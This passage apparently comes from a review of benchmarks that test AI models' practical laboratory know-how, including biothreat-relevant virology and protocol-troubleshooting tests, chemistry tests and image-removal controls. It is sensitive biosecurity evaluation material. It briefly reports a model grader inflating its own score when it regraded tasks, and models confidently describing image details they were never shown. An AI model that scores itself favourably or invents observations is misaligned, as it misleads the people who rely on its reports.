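Twelve other experts with PhDs took the test, and the 80th percentile of their scores was only 36.4%. Some answers may depend on one laboratory's practices, which an expert from elsewhere couldn't know. Every model scored below 36.4% in August 2025, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached 48.0% in July 2026.

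OpenAI also has a private multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge relevant to biological threats, made with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Some questions have answers that people learn only by working in the field or tracking down the right scientist, which is weak tacit knowledge in Collins's terms. The others have answers known only to people who have tried the procedure, which is closer to his somatic tacit knowledge. But an answer written down as one of four options is no longer tacit, and a model may be able to reason its way to it.

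| OpenAI test | Questions | Expert score used as threshold | Best GPT-5.6 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108, short answer | 54% | 43.5% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156, short answer | 36.4% | 48.0% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60, multiple choice | 80% | 84.1% |

The 84.1% counts every refusal as a correct answer, which can raise a score considerably. An earlier model, GPT-5.4, scored 65% on the same test without this adjustment and 83.8% with it.

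OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 did slightly worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on both TroubleshootingBench and the multiple-choice test. It suggests that the differences may be noise and that the tests may be saturated, meaning they no longer separate better models from worse ones. Saturation at 48% would be odd for an ordinary exam, but it would make sense here if many of the remaining answers cannot be worked out from the text.

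OpenAI has continued to use both short-answer tests, and reports that its specialised life-science model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, matched or beat GPT-5.5 on each. The nonprofit SecureBio has its own text-only test, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers practical techniques and troubleshooting for methods that an expert panel considered essential in any molecular biology laboratory. GPT-5.6 Sol's best score on it was 60.0%.

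### Benchling's record of real changes

Experts thought up the failures in all these tests. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from changes that scientists had actually made. The team works at Benchling, whose software many biologists use to plan and record experiments. They compared published protocols with the versions that scientists had adapted on Benchling, and turned the differences into 149 tasks from 96 protocols. *K-Bench* (2026), a test built from requests that users sent to a scientific AI agent, describes this as the closest approach to its own, because the tasks come from practice and were not invented for measurement.

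The model receives a published protocol and a question worded as a scientist might ask it, and it can search the internet. The main purpose of 29 tasks is troubleshooting, while others involve checking a plan, interpreting a result or deciding what to record. At least two scientists with PhDs and three years' experience reviewed each task.

Another AI model grades each answer against a list of criteria, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each. Every criterion also has a weight, *w*, for its importance, so with points *p* the score is

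score = Σ(*w* × *p*) ÷ Σ(*w* × 2)

Suppose an answer earns 1 point on a criterion with weight 3 and 2 points on a criterion with weight 1. Its score is (3 + 2) ÷ (6 + 2), or 62.5%.

Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic, came first with 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Taking the best of ten attempts raised Opus 5's score to about 75%, but a scientist would need to know which attempt was best. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the nine models, did the grading. Opus 5 still came first when it regraded 20 of the tasks itself, but it gave every model higher marks and raised its own score the most, from 55.0% to 65.6%.

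Sivakumar and colleagues found that models were relatively good at reasoning from evidence to a conclusion. They were worse when a task called for tacit knowledge or a sense of what an expert would consider the most likely explanation or the best approach. This finding comes from an informal look at the failures, and there is no expert baseline. The tasks were also chosen to be difficult, so 59.2% may understate how well Opus 5 handles everyday adjustments.

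In Benchling's announcement, *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Singhal says that models sometimes treated a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it was not. If the written question described that evidence, someone had already noticed it and the model still failed to act on it, so better vision would not have prevented the error.

Real edits record only the know-how that a scientist was able to write down, such as a longer incubation or a different reagent. A scientist who also learned to tilt the tube slightly while pouring probably never added that to the protocol. BenchBench-Protocol is therefore a good source of weak tacit knowledge but a poor source of manual and sensory skills.

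### Predicting whether a reaction will work

In chemistry, the answer key can come from running the reaction instead of from an expert's opinion. Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) took this approach in *onepot-Bench 0*, using unpublished results from the automated laboratory of their company, Onepot AI. They chose 80 reactions from each of eight common types. The model is given the starting materials, the intended product and the conditions, including the catalyst, solvent, temperature and time, and predicts whether the reaction succeeded. Half of the reactions had worked, so guessing would score 50%.

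Claude Opus 5 again had the best average among the language models, at 65%, which is 30% of the way from chance to a perfect score. A simple statistical model trained on the company's own data averaged 76%, or 52% of the way. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models, which had no such examples to learn from, but it shows that the questions contained enough information for a considerably better score.

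The same models are very good at chemistry they can work out from a molecule's structure. Opus 5 averaged 95.9% on questions such as how many rings a molecule has or how much it weighs. Extra reasoning helped with those questions but not with predicting reactions, where Opus 5 scored 65% at its lowest reasoning setting and 62% at its highest. Wang and colleagues argue that chemists generally cannot deduce from first principles whether a reaction will work, and need a feel for how similar reactions have gone.

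Most models outside the Claude family were also too optimistic. A model that always predicts success scores 50% when half the reactions in the set worked, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50% on Suzuki couplings at every reasoning setting.

A second task was closer to a decision at the bench. Wang and colleagues showed models 95 pairs of Suzuki couplings, each pair differing only in the catalyst, and asked which catalyst was the better choice. In each pair, one reaction had worked and the other had failed. No model did significantly better than chance. But with only 95 pairs, a model would have to get about 60% right to rule out guessing with confidence, so the test could have missed a small amount of skill.

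## The Virology Capabilities Test: troubleshooting with and without images

The Virology Capabilities Test contains practical questions about laboratory work with viruses, and just over two-thirds of them include an image. SecureBio developed it with the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what the scientist should do next. Like ProtocolQA, the test covers troubleshooting, but part of the evidence is often in an image and the problems come from the question writers' own experience.

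Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited SecureBio's tests in safety documents for major releases. Scores on one of these tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, are hard to compare because some developers run the whole test and others run only the questions without images.

### How SecureBio built the test

SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and almost six years on average, partly by approaching them at the American Society for Virology's annual meeting. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions, drawn from problems in their own laboratories. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions, and neither side knew who the other was. Non-experts then tried to answer the questions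 by searching the web, and SecureBio removed the ones they got right. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only.

The search step removed facts that a beginner could look up. Published answers could still remain if they were scattered or hard to recognise. SecureBio also excluded general molecular and cell biology methods, and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

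The questions also work in an open-ended form, but the usual version lists four to ten statements, and the model has to pick out every true one. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the scoring rule as

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ],

where N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of true statements in question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set that the model chose. The bracket counts as 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they differ at all. A model that finds three of four true statements therefore gets nothing for that question.

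This rule makes guessing almost useless. Even on a four-statement question, coin tosses would succeed only one time in 16.

### A baseline of matched specialists

SecureBio asked expert virologists which methods they knew best and gave each a set of questions on those methods. They still averaged only 22.1%.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 36 experts took part, and the 78th percentile of their scores was 30.8%. OpenAI rounds this to 31% and uses it as a warning threshold. Anthropic instead uses the average, 22.1%.

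The strict scoring explains part of the low average. If mistakes are independent, a virologist who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time will get all five statements in a question right only 22% of the time (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22). Someone who is right about 89% of the statements would score 56%, which is close to the best recent model scores. The gap between experts and models may therefore be much smaller on individual statements than in the overall scores.

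Troubleshooting at the bench also differs from taking the test. When an experiment fails, a virologist needs one sensible thing to try next, and the result will help them choose the step after that. They seldom have to judge a complete list of possible explanations at once.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

In SecureBio's 2025 results, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. SecureBio also compared o3 with each expert on the questions that expert had answered, and o3 outscored 34 of the 36 experts (94%). Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert.

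Scores have continued to rise. In April 2026, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives GPT-5.6 Sol a slightly higher score than GPT-5.5 when run without Codex, OpenAI's software for running it as an agent.

| Model | Tested by | Date of result | Score, images included |
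|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SecureBio | 2025 | 33.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | SecureBio | 2025 | 37.6% |
| o3 | SecureBio | 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio | June 2026 | about 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 55.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | September 2026 | 58% |

The order of the most recent models means little. In 2026, Anthropic changed the software it uses to run the test and scored two older models with both versions. With the old software, Claude Opus 5 scored 59% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 56%. With the new software, Opus 5 scored 55% and Mythos 5 scored 59%. Anthropic does not regard these differences as meaningful, and they are about as large as the differences between companies in the table.

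Narrow error margins don't settle the ranking either. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% plus or minus 0.3 points, after running the test at least ten times. Repeating the test shows how much a model's answers vary between runs, but a different set of 322 similar questions could easily move the score by about three points, because some questions would suit the model better than others.

Refusals also complicate the comparison. OpenAI reports that Astra's score rises from 55.8% to 63.1% if every refusal counts as a correct answer, a difference of about 24 questions. Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the scores.

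Even the 2025 figures come from more than one version of the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that the developers' reports on o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used an early version with slightly different questions. Google's report gave error margins but no expert baseline, while OpenAI's gave the baseline but no error margins.

### Experts who disagree with the experts

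The answer key records what a few virologists agreed was the right way to handle each problem. When another virologist answers differently, they may be wrong, or their laboratory may do things differently for good reasons. The strict scoring amplifies the effect of these differences, because a virologist who disagrees with the key about a single statement gets the whole question wrong.

SecureBio had not expected individual experts to match the consensus so rarely, or models to match it so well. It suggests that the models' training text contains a strong record of what virologists collectively think, so asking a model is a little like polling a crowd, which often does better than its typical member.

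If that is right, comparing a model with one virologist is a little unfair to the virologist, because scientists with a failed experiment usually ask several people. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's summary remembers showing pictures, as a PhD student, to colleagues who had spent between two and twenty years on variations of the same technique. For that student, it would be more relevant to compare the model's advice with those colleagues' combined advice, but SecureBio's summary gives no score for a group of experts working together.

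A model that matches the consensus will also share its mistakes. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and began to wonder how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard. If the key were wrong on 15% of the questions, a perfect virologist would score 85%, and a model that learned to correct those mistakes would lose marks.

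Nobody outside the project can tell how far this affects current scores. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* looked at three tests and found that models had largely saturated all but the Virology Capabilities Test. In September 2026 OpenAI was considering retiring two of its own tests for the same reason, but not this one. Scores between 52% and 59% leave plenty of room for improvement, but some of it may be unreachable if the remaining questions have disputed answers.

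### How tacit the knowledge was

SecureBio argues more broadly that models have pieced together information from papers, online forums and patents, and so can now supply tacit knowledge that people used to get only from experienced colleagues. On this account, knowledge that was tacit for any one expert was already spread across a large amount of text.

A sceptic could reply that such knowledge was only ever weakly tacit. The way SecureBio built the test supports this view. For every question, a virologist had to write the answer as statements that are either true or false, so the test left out any know-how the virologist could not put into words. The search step also supports it, since it selected answers that were hard to find, which is part of what makes knowledge weakly tacit.

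The sceptic is right that this know-how is only weakly tacit, but the result still matters. Much of the know-how that Collins's laser builders lacked was also weakly tacit, such as where to mount a capacitor, and lacking it still delayed them by months. A model that supplies this kind of know-how on request removes a real obstacle. The test cannot show that models have acquired a virologist's manual skills and trained senses, and SecureBio's evidence gives no reason to think they have.

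SecureBio's explanation of how the models do it is also only one possibility, since a model might work out an answer from general biology without having read a description of the problem. SecureBio notes that models were beating the median expert before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in autumn 2024. That suggests broad knowledge was enough for an early lead. But o3, a reasoning model, scored about ten points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not one. Both explanations could easily be partly true. Models may also be good at spotting hints in how people word true and false statements, which would help them on any test of this form.

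Developers have not settled what the test measures either. Meta's report on Code World Model, an open model for writing computer code, lists the test under "Knowledge (Formal and Tacit)" but presents the results under experimental design. OpenAI classes it as a test of practical laboratory ability. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that the test answers doubts about earlier tests that concentrated on theory. That is fair insofar as the questions are about practical problems, but Mueller and Donoughe still call the link between test scores and real-world risk an open question.

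### Running the test without its images

The images are a large part of what distinguishes this test from ProtocolQA, but developers often leave them out. Meta excluded every task with images when it assessed Code World Model, leaving 101 text questions. Code World Model scored 23.8%, close to the 22.0% that Meta gives for human experts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7%, the highest of the three models Meta ran for comparison. With so few questions, the error margins were six to eight points in each direction, so Code World Model could plausibly have been a little better or a little worse than the experts.

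Reflection AI did something similar with Beam, its first open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). The company used a July 2026 revision of the test, left out the 172 of its 279 questions that need images, and ran 13 models three times each on the other 107.

Beam scored 52%, level with DeepSeek V4 Pro and behind GLM-5.2 at 56.4% and Inkling 1T at 55.5%. The experts scored 21.1% on the same text questions. Reflection AI warns against treating these figures as results for the complete test.

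People can easily leave out that warning when they copy the scores into a comparison. GLM-5.2's 56.4% looks slightly better than GPT-6 Astra's 55.8%, but Astra answered 322 questions, most of them with images, and GLM-5.2 answered 107 without any. The two models also took different versions of the test. The revised version has 49 fewer image questions than the original and six more text questions, so SecureBio did more than delete bad questions.

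Small details of marking can also affect scores. Reflection AI's instructions used a dollar sign to show where the answer should go, and some models copied the sign into their answers. The marking program would have treated those answers as missing, so Reflection AI removed the sign before marking.

A text-only score is still useful because it measures how well a model can troubleshoot a virology experiment that somebody has already described, and text is the only way people could consult a model that cannot take images. It also allows a fair comparison between models that answered the same questions. The text questions do not seem to be easier for people, since experts scored 21.1% on them and 22.1% on the whole original test. But a text-only score does not measure whether a model would misread a photograph.

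An image-removed control would ask the image questions with their pictures hidden. Running only the text questions does not do this, and comparing text questions with image questions cannot replace it, because one group may be harder than the other.

### What the totals reveal about the image questions

Published scores for the image questions alone would help a little. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio plots one score for the full test and another for the text questions, but gives no separate score for the image questions. Anyone who has the first two can work out the third. If a model scores F on all 322 original questions and T on the 101 text questions, its score on the 221 image questions is

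I = (322 × F − 101 × T) ÷ 221.

For instance, a model with 54% overall and 60% on the text questions must have scored about 51% on the image questions.

Even without T, the overall score sets a minimum for Astra's score on the image questions. Astra's 55.8% is about 180 correct answers. If it had answered all 101 text questions correctly, which is very unlikely, the other 79 correct answers would have been on image questions, for a score of about 36%. That is still well above the experts' overall average of 22.1%, so Astra's lead cannot come entirely from the text questions.

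This calculation shows that Astra does well on questions that include images, but not that it reads the images well. For example, the text of a question might say that a spot on a chromatography plate has a long tail, with a photograph showing the tail and statements listing possible causes. A model could answer correctly without seeing the photograph. If the text asked only what was wrong with the plate, the model would have to find the tail in the photograph, although a statement such as "the sample was too concentrated" might still give it a hint.

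There is no public breakdown of the 221 image questions by type. SecureBio's summary includes no control with the images removed, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found no example questions in any of the developers' reports it examined. Keeping the questions private is reasonable, since the test covers methods that people could misuse and published questions tend to end up in training data. But it also means outsiders cannot check how much the images matter.

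SecureBio has more direct evidence from conversations with GPT-5.5. One of its experts showed the model two figures from an unpublished study, and it interpreted both correctly and more completely than GPT-5.4 had. This is encouraging, but it is only two images. Scientists also usually prepare figures so that the important result is easy to see, which isn't true of a photograph taken at the bench to find out why an experiment failed.

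## MaCBench: the same science as text and as pictures

Researchers can measure how much a written description helps a model by asking it the same question twice, once with a picture and once with the picture's contents written out. MaCBench, a test of chemistry and materials science, includes several such comparisons. In *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research*, Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues (2025) gave the test to four leading models of 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision.

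MaCBench has 779 multiple-choice questions and 374 numerical ones, in three parts that follow the stages of a research project. The first part, data extraction, involves reading tables, graphs and drawings of molecules. The second, understanding experiments, uses photographs of laboratories and pictures of crystal structures. The third involves interpreting results, such as spectra and microscope images. The team made most of the pictures itself, for example by building and photographing laboratory set-ups, so models were less likely to have seen them in training.

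Only 80 of the questions, about 7%, use laboratory photographs. Tables and plots account for 35%. The overall score therefore mainly measures how well a model reads scientific figures.

### Accuracy above chance

Alampara and colleagues report each score as

relative accuracy = accuracy − chance accuracy.

Chance accuracy on multiple-choice questions is the score from picking options at random. On numerical questions, it is the score from always answering with the average of the topic's correct answers. A numerical answer usually counts as correct if it is within 1% of the right value, though some questions allow 5%.

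Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, identified laboratory equipment correctly 84% of the time, while random guessing would be right 27% of the time. Its relative accuracy was therefore 84 − 27 = 57 percentage points. A perfect score would be 73 points, so Claude got 78% of the way from chance to perfect.

### Equipment, safety and shapes

On only 25 questions about recognizing equipment, three models scored between 84% and 87%, and Llama scored 53%. Alampara and colleagues call this performance near-perfect, which somewhat overstates it. Claude and Gemini did better with hand-drawn molecules, matching 97% of them to the right structure.

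The models were worse at judging laboratory scenes than at recognising equipment. They averaged 46% when comparing the safety of two set-ups, where guessing would score 19%, and 33% on questions about a single photograph, where guessing would score 11%. Alampara and colleagues conclude from this difference that these models could not fill the gaps in tacit knowledge discussed in biosecurity. That is a lot to conclude from 55 questions about laboratory safety, especially as many safety rules are written down and so are not tacit.

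The models were also weak at spatial reasoning. When shown two isomers, which are molecules made of the same atoms in different arrangements, they named the relationship correctly 24% of the time, only 10 points above chance. They did only slightly better when they were also given the molecules in SMILES, a notation for writing a structure as a line of characters (ethanol is CCO). So misreading the drawings was probably not the whole problem.

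Writing a picture out as text helps only if the model reads that kind of text well, and SMILES is also difficult for models. *ChemInsight* (2026), a more recent chemistry test, found that language models could usually predict a compound's properties once they had recognised it, but that handling SMILES was still a major bottleneck.

One of the spatial results appears to be a mistake. Alampara and colleagues write that the models scored 24% at assigning stereochemistry (the arrangement of a molecule's atoms in space), close to the 22% expected by chance. In their detailed results, however, the average on these questions is 47%.

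The models did badly with images from atomic force microscopes, which map a surface by running a very fine tip over it. They averaged about 25% on questions such as how wide a feature was, although the images had clear legends. Adding an explanation of the legends and scales to the question made no difference, so the models probably had trouble with measuring the image rather than with understanding its labels.

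### The same information in two forms

The clearest comparison between text and images uses X-ray diffraction. A chemist aims X-rays at a solid and records how strongly they scatter at each angle. The positions and heights of the peaks in the resulting graph help to identify the crystal. In one task, the models had to find the position of the highest peak. They received the graph as an image in one version and its angles and intensities as text in the other.

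They averaged 74% with the graph and 100% with the text, a difference of 26 percentage points. Alampara and colleagues describe this as an increase of nearly 35%, which is the relative change.

Most of that difference came from Llama, which went from 30% to 100%. GPT-4o gained 20 points and Gemini 15. Claude gained nothing, because it had already read every graph correctly. Without Llama, the average difference would have been about 12 points.

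Alampara and colleagues report that text beat images in every comparison of this kind. The average raw scores agree, but the chance level also changed between versions:

| Task | Questions | Image score | Text score | Chance, image | Chance, text | Change in lead over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the highest peak | 20 | 73.8% | 100% | 23% | 26% | +23.3 points |
| Rank the three highest peaks | 20 | 28.5% | 36.5% | 23% | 25% | +6.0 points |
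| Match the pattern to a crystal type | 20 | 38.0% | 55.5% | 25% | 35% | +7.5 points |
| Read a table of compositions | 308 | 53.3% | 71.5% | 29% | 63% | −15.8 points |

In the last row, the models scored 18 points higher when they received the tables as text, but guessing would have scored 34 points higher, so relative to chance they did worse with text. The two versions probably differed in how they set up the answers, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the picture. This task also has far more questions than the other three combined.

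Ranking the peaks was hard in both forms. Even when given all the numbers as text, the models averaged only 36.5%, and Claude did slightly worse with the text than with the graph. Reading the images better would not have fixed most of these errors.

A fifth task was to calculate the volume of a crystal's repeating unit from its dimensions. Alampara and colleagues found that scores differed by four points depending on whether the dimensions were printed in the picture or written in the question. When the dimensions appeared in both places instead of only in the picture, Llama's score rose from 43% to 74%, while Claude's went from 96% to 95%. So by 2024, a strong model could read clearly printed numbers from an image with little or no loss of accuracy.

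None of these tasks is much like looking at a failed experiment. A diffraction graph already records measurements, so writing out its values loses little that matters for finding the highest peak. A photograph of a smeared chromatography plate has no equivalent list of values, and anyone who describes it in words has already noticed some of what matters, as with ProtocolQA. The gap between text and pictures could easily be larger for such photographs than for graphs.

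*ChemVTS-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with newer models and questions from Chinese high-school chemistry exams. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on questions given as images and 81.1% on those given as text. But the two scores can't be compared fairly, because the image score covers 445 questions and the text score covers only the 95 whose structures could be converted to SMILES.

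The consistency figures are more useful because they compare two forms of the same 95 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was either right both times or wrong both times on 86 questions, and GPT-5 on 69. GPT-5 was right in one form and wrong in the other on the remaining 26, more than a quarter, though some of those differences may have been ordinary variation between runs.

### Steps, vocabulary and instructions

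Alampara and colleagues also varied the number of reasoning steps. On the same graphs, the models found the highest peak 74% of the time but ranked the top three correctly 28% of the time. They averaged about 80% when calculating a crystal's volume but 33% when calculating its density, which also requires working out the mass of the atoms inside.

However, the models did not do substantially worse on multi-step tasks in every experiment. Another set of questions used graphs of how much gas a material takes up as the pressure rises. For capacity, the models scored 87% when comparing materials and 70% when ordering them. For working capacity, the amount of gas a material can take up and release in use, they scored 57% when comparing and 60% when ordering.

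A variation on the spectra questions helps separate seeing from interpreting. Given spectra that chemists use to work out a molecule's structure, the models answered 35% of the questions correctly. When they only had to count the peaks or signals, they scored 62%. Chance was about 25% in both cases. So the models often saw the signals but couldn't interpret them. They also miscounted fairly often, and an analysis that starts from a miscount will probably be wrong.

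Rewording questions in plain language raised the models' average score from 60% to 87% when they ranked materials by how strongly they held a gas, but lowered it from 87% to 69% when they compared capacities. For some questions, even replacing the word "image" with "diagram" or "plot" changed the results considerably, especially for Gemini. A small difference between two models could therefore come from the wording.

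Step-by-step instructions can supply weak tacit knowledge. They raised the average score on the spectra from 35% to 45%, although Llama got worse, and the average on laboratory safety by only two points. Alampara and colleagues single out Claude as the model that did not benefit. Its score on the electronic structure of materials did fall from 70% to 48%, but the score expected from guessing also fell, from 46% to 26%, so Claude's lead over guessing hardly changed.

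The team also counted Google results for each crystal structure. Models tended to be right about structures that appear more often online, even when they only had to count the kinds of atom in the picture. Alampara and colleagues suggest that the models may have been matching familiar patterns instead of reasoning. Another possible explanation is that well-known crystals, such as table salt, are often simpler.

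### Newer models on MaCBench

Newer models have surpassed the 2024 scores. Inspect Evals' *MaCBench*, part of a public collection of AI tests, reports results from 2026 on all 1,153 questions. In raw accuracy, GPT-5-nano, a small model, scored 68.8% in March and GPT-5.2 scored 72.6% in April, compared with 54% for GPT-4o. The overall chance level is 21%, so the lead over guessing grew from 33 points for GPT-4o to about 52 for GPT-5.2.

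That is a large improvement, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since. But the published totals do not show which tasks GPT-5.2 improved on, and the 2026 runs did not include the earlier comparisons between text and images. The model might therefore have become better at reading images, at reasoning, or at both.

### Chemistry Olympiad questions without their pictures

Removing the picture is a simpler experiment, because nobody has to write out its contents. Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams*, using questions from the US National Chemistry Olympiad, a competition for high-school students. They collected 473 four-option multiple-choice questions with images, set between 1999 and 2025. The images include tables, charts, molecules and apparatus.

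When given the images, GPT-5 came first among 40 models, averaging 93.2% across the local and national exams. It scored 86.3% on the picture questions in the 2025 national exam, against an estimated 44.6% for the students. A strong model could still struggle with questions about apparatus. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 97.5% of them correctly in the local exams but only 77.1% in the national ones.

Cui and colleagues then removed the images for five of the models. The effect depended heavily on how good the model was:

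| Model | Local exams, with image | Change without image | National exams, with image | Change without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.9% | +2.4 points | 30.5% | not given here |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48.4% | −9.3 points | 51.6% | −15.6 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.9% | −33.3 points | 78.2% | −40.9 points |
| o4-mini | 87.7% | −35.8 points | 87.7% | −41.3 points |

The accuracy gain from removing images, highlighted in the paper's summary, was for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a very small model that started only slightly above the 25% chance level. The gain of 2.4 points is about five questions, so luck could explain it. Cui and colleagues suggest that pictures distract models that cannot interpret them, which is plausible, but this result is weak evidence for it.

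The stronger models clearly used the pictures, but o4-mini still scored about 52% on the local exams without them, twice the chance level. It could apparently answer many questions from the text alone, by using general chemistry or ruling out unlikely options.

Cui and colleagues also removed the question and left only the picture and the answer options. On the local exams, o4-mini still scored about 59%. Answer options can reveal a lot about the missing question. For example, if four possible names appear beside a picture of a molecule, it is fairly obvious that the task is to name the molecule.

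Some errors on picture questions had little to do with vision. When Cui and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini to work step by step, its score on the local exams rose from 48% to 75% with the same pictures.

They also used a finer version of the control to find which parts of an image affect a model's answer. They slid a black square across the image and measured how much the model's confidence dropped at each position. In one question about the arrangement of atoms in space, the model at first relied on a small part of the drawing, but it used several relevant parts when it reasoned step by step.

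### What an image-removed control can reveal

If a model's score falls to chance without the images, the questions require the images and the model was using them. If the score barely changes, the text may reveal the answer, or the model may be failing to use images that would have helped. A small drop does not prove poor vision, because the model may be able to read the images but not need them to answer.

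In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran this control on six widely used tests with four leading models of late 2025. Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy on average. One of the tests, MicroVQA, has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and about 44% without them, so it kept 71% of its score.

Some of the score that models kept without images came from lucky guesses. If every MicroVQA question has five options, random guessing scores 20% on average. GPT-5.1's lead over chance fell from 41.5 points with images to about 24 without them, so it kept 57% of that lead. Guessing matters more on a yes/no test, where a model that scores 70% with images would keep 71% of its score by answering at random.

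Luck cannot explain everything, however. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same test, it beat the leading multimodal models, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have learned patterns in how the test's writers worded their questions and answers.

The wording of the control matters too. GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they simply left the image out. When images were left out without comment, models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Telling a model that the image is missing may therefore lead researchers to underestimate how much it can get from the text. In practice, if a chemist's photograph of a plate fails to upload, the model might diagnose the plate anyway.

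Asadi and colleagues suggest removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without its image. This left 240 of the MicroVQA questions, on which GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% with the images. But the method discards many good questions. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right by luck on 49% of the questions. The remaining questions are also more likely to have wording that points to a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below chance. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating these scores as absolute measures.

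### LifeSciBench: tasks with and without files

OpenAI released LifeSciBench in June 2026, with 750 tasks written by 173 scientists. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, describes tasks that resemble requests to a knowledgeable colleague, such as interpreting data, designing an experiment or troubleshooting a result. The model gives one free-form answer and may search the internet. A grader awards points for specific facts, calculations and decisions, about 25 per task, and an answer passes with at least 70% of the available points.

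GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised life-science model, passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks and 28.1% of those with attached files or web links. GPT-5.5 passed 29.9% and 21.9%. GPT-Rosalind's two rates are consistent with its overall pass rate of 36.1% if just over half of the tasks have files or links, which matches the 53% that need at least one file.

The 17-point gap may reflect more than difficulty with pictures, because the second group also includes DNA and protein sequences, spreadsheets, scientific articles, molecular structures and raw output from instruments, and 37 of its tasks include web links. In one task, the model receives three data files from a tumour sample and has to group the measurements, identify the cell types and recommend treatments, which is mostly data analysis. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) attributes some of the difficulty to complex figures and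 some to large sequence files.

The two groups also contain different tasks. Scientists who attach a file probably want a calculation or an exact sequence more often than those who ask a question in words. GPT-Rosalind passed only 14.8% of tasks with numerical answers, and such tasks might have been harder even if the model had received everything as text. *MatSciBench* (2025), a materials science test, has the same limitation. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.4% on its text questions and 51.4% on its image questions, but the two sets contained different questions.

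The pass mark can also exaggerate a difference. An answer needs 70% of the points to pass, so a small loss of points can cause a large drop in the pass rate. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half of the points but passed less than 20% of the time.

Comparing the two models gives another reason to be cautious about treating the gap as a measure of poor vision. The gap is 17 points for GPT-Rosalind and 8 for GPT-5.5, which would imply that GPT-Rosalind has worse vision, yet it did better on both groups of tasks. A simpler explanation is that its specialised training helped more with written scientific questions, where it scored 15 points higher than GPT-5.5, than with files and links, where it scored 6 points higher.

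## LabOPBench: decisions during chemical synthesis

*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asks models what a chemist should conclude or do next, whereas most questions in MaCBench ask what a figure shows. For each question, the model receives one or more images and a short account of the experiment so far, with no answer options to choose from. The test was released in October 2026 and has 756 questions, 664 from organic synthesis and 92 from materials science.

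Twenty-two people wrote the questions from real laboratory materials. All had at least three years of laboratory experience, and 20 had at least five. Two other experts reviewed each question, and a third settled serious disagreements. A language model then tidied the wording but added no scientific content.

### The decisions and the images

The questions cover four kinds of judgement: what state an experiment is in, what probably caused a problem, what could go wrong, and what to do next. Li and colleagues sort the synthesis questions by stage of the work.

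| Category | Questions | Average of eight models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation (planning and safety) | 67 | 40.2% | 49.1% |
| Monitoring a reaction | 30 | 50.8% | 65.0% |
| Separating and purifying the product | 425 | 34.9% | 40.3% |
| Identifying the product | 142 | 41.7% | 48.0% |
| Materials science | 92 | 52.2% | 59.8% |

TLC accounts for 201 questions, more than a quarter of the test. The test also includes photographs of reactions, but the whole monitoring category has only 30 questions. Other images show instrument screens, spectra and samples under a microscope.

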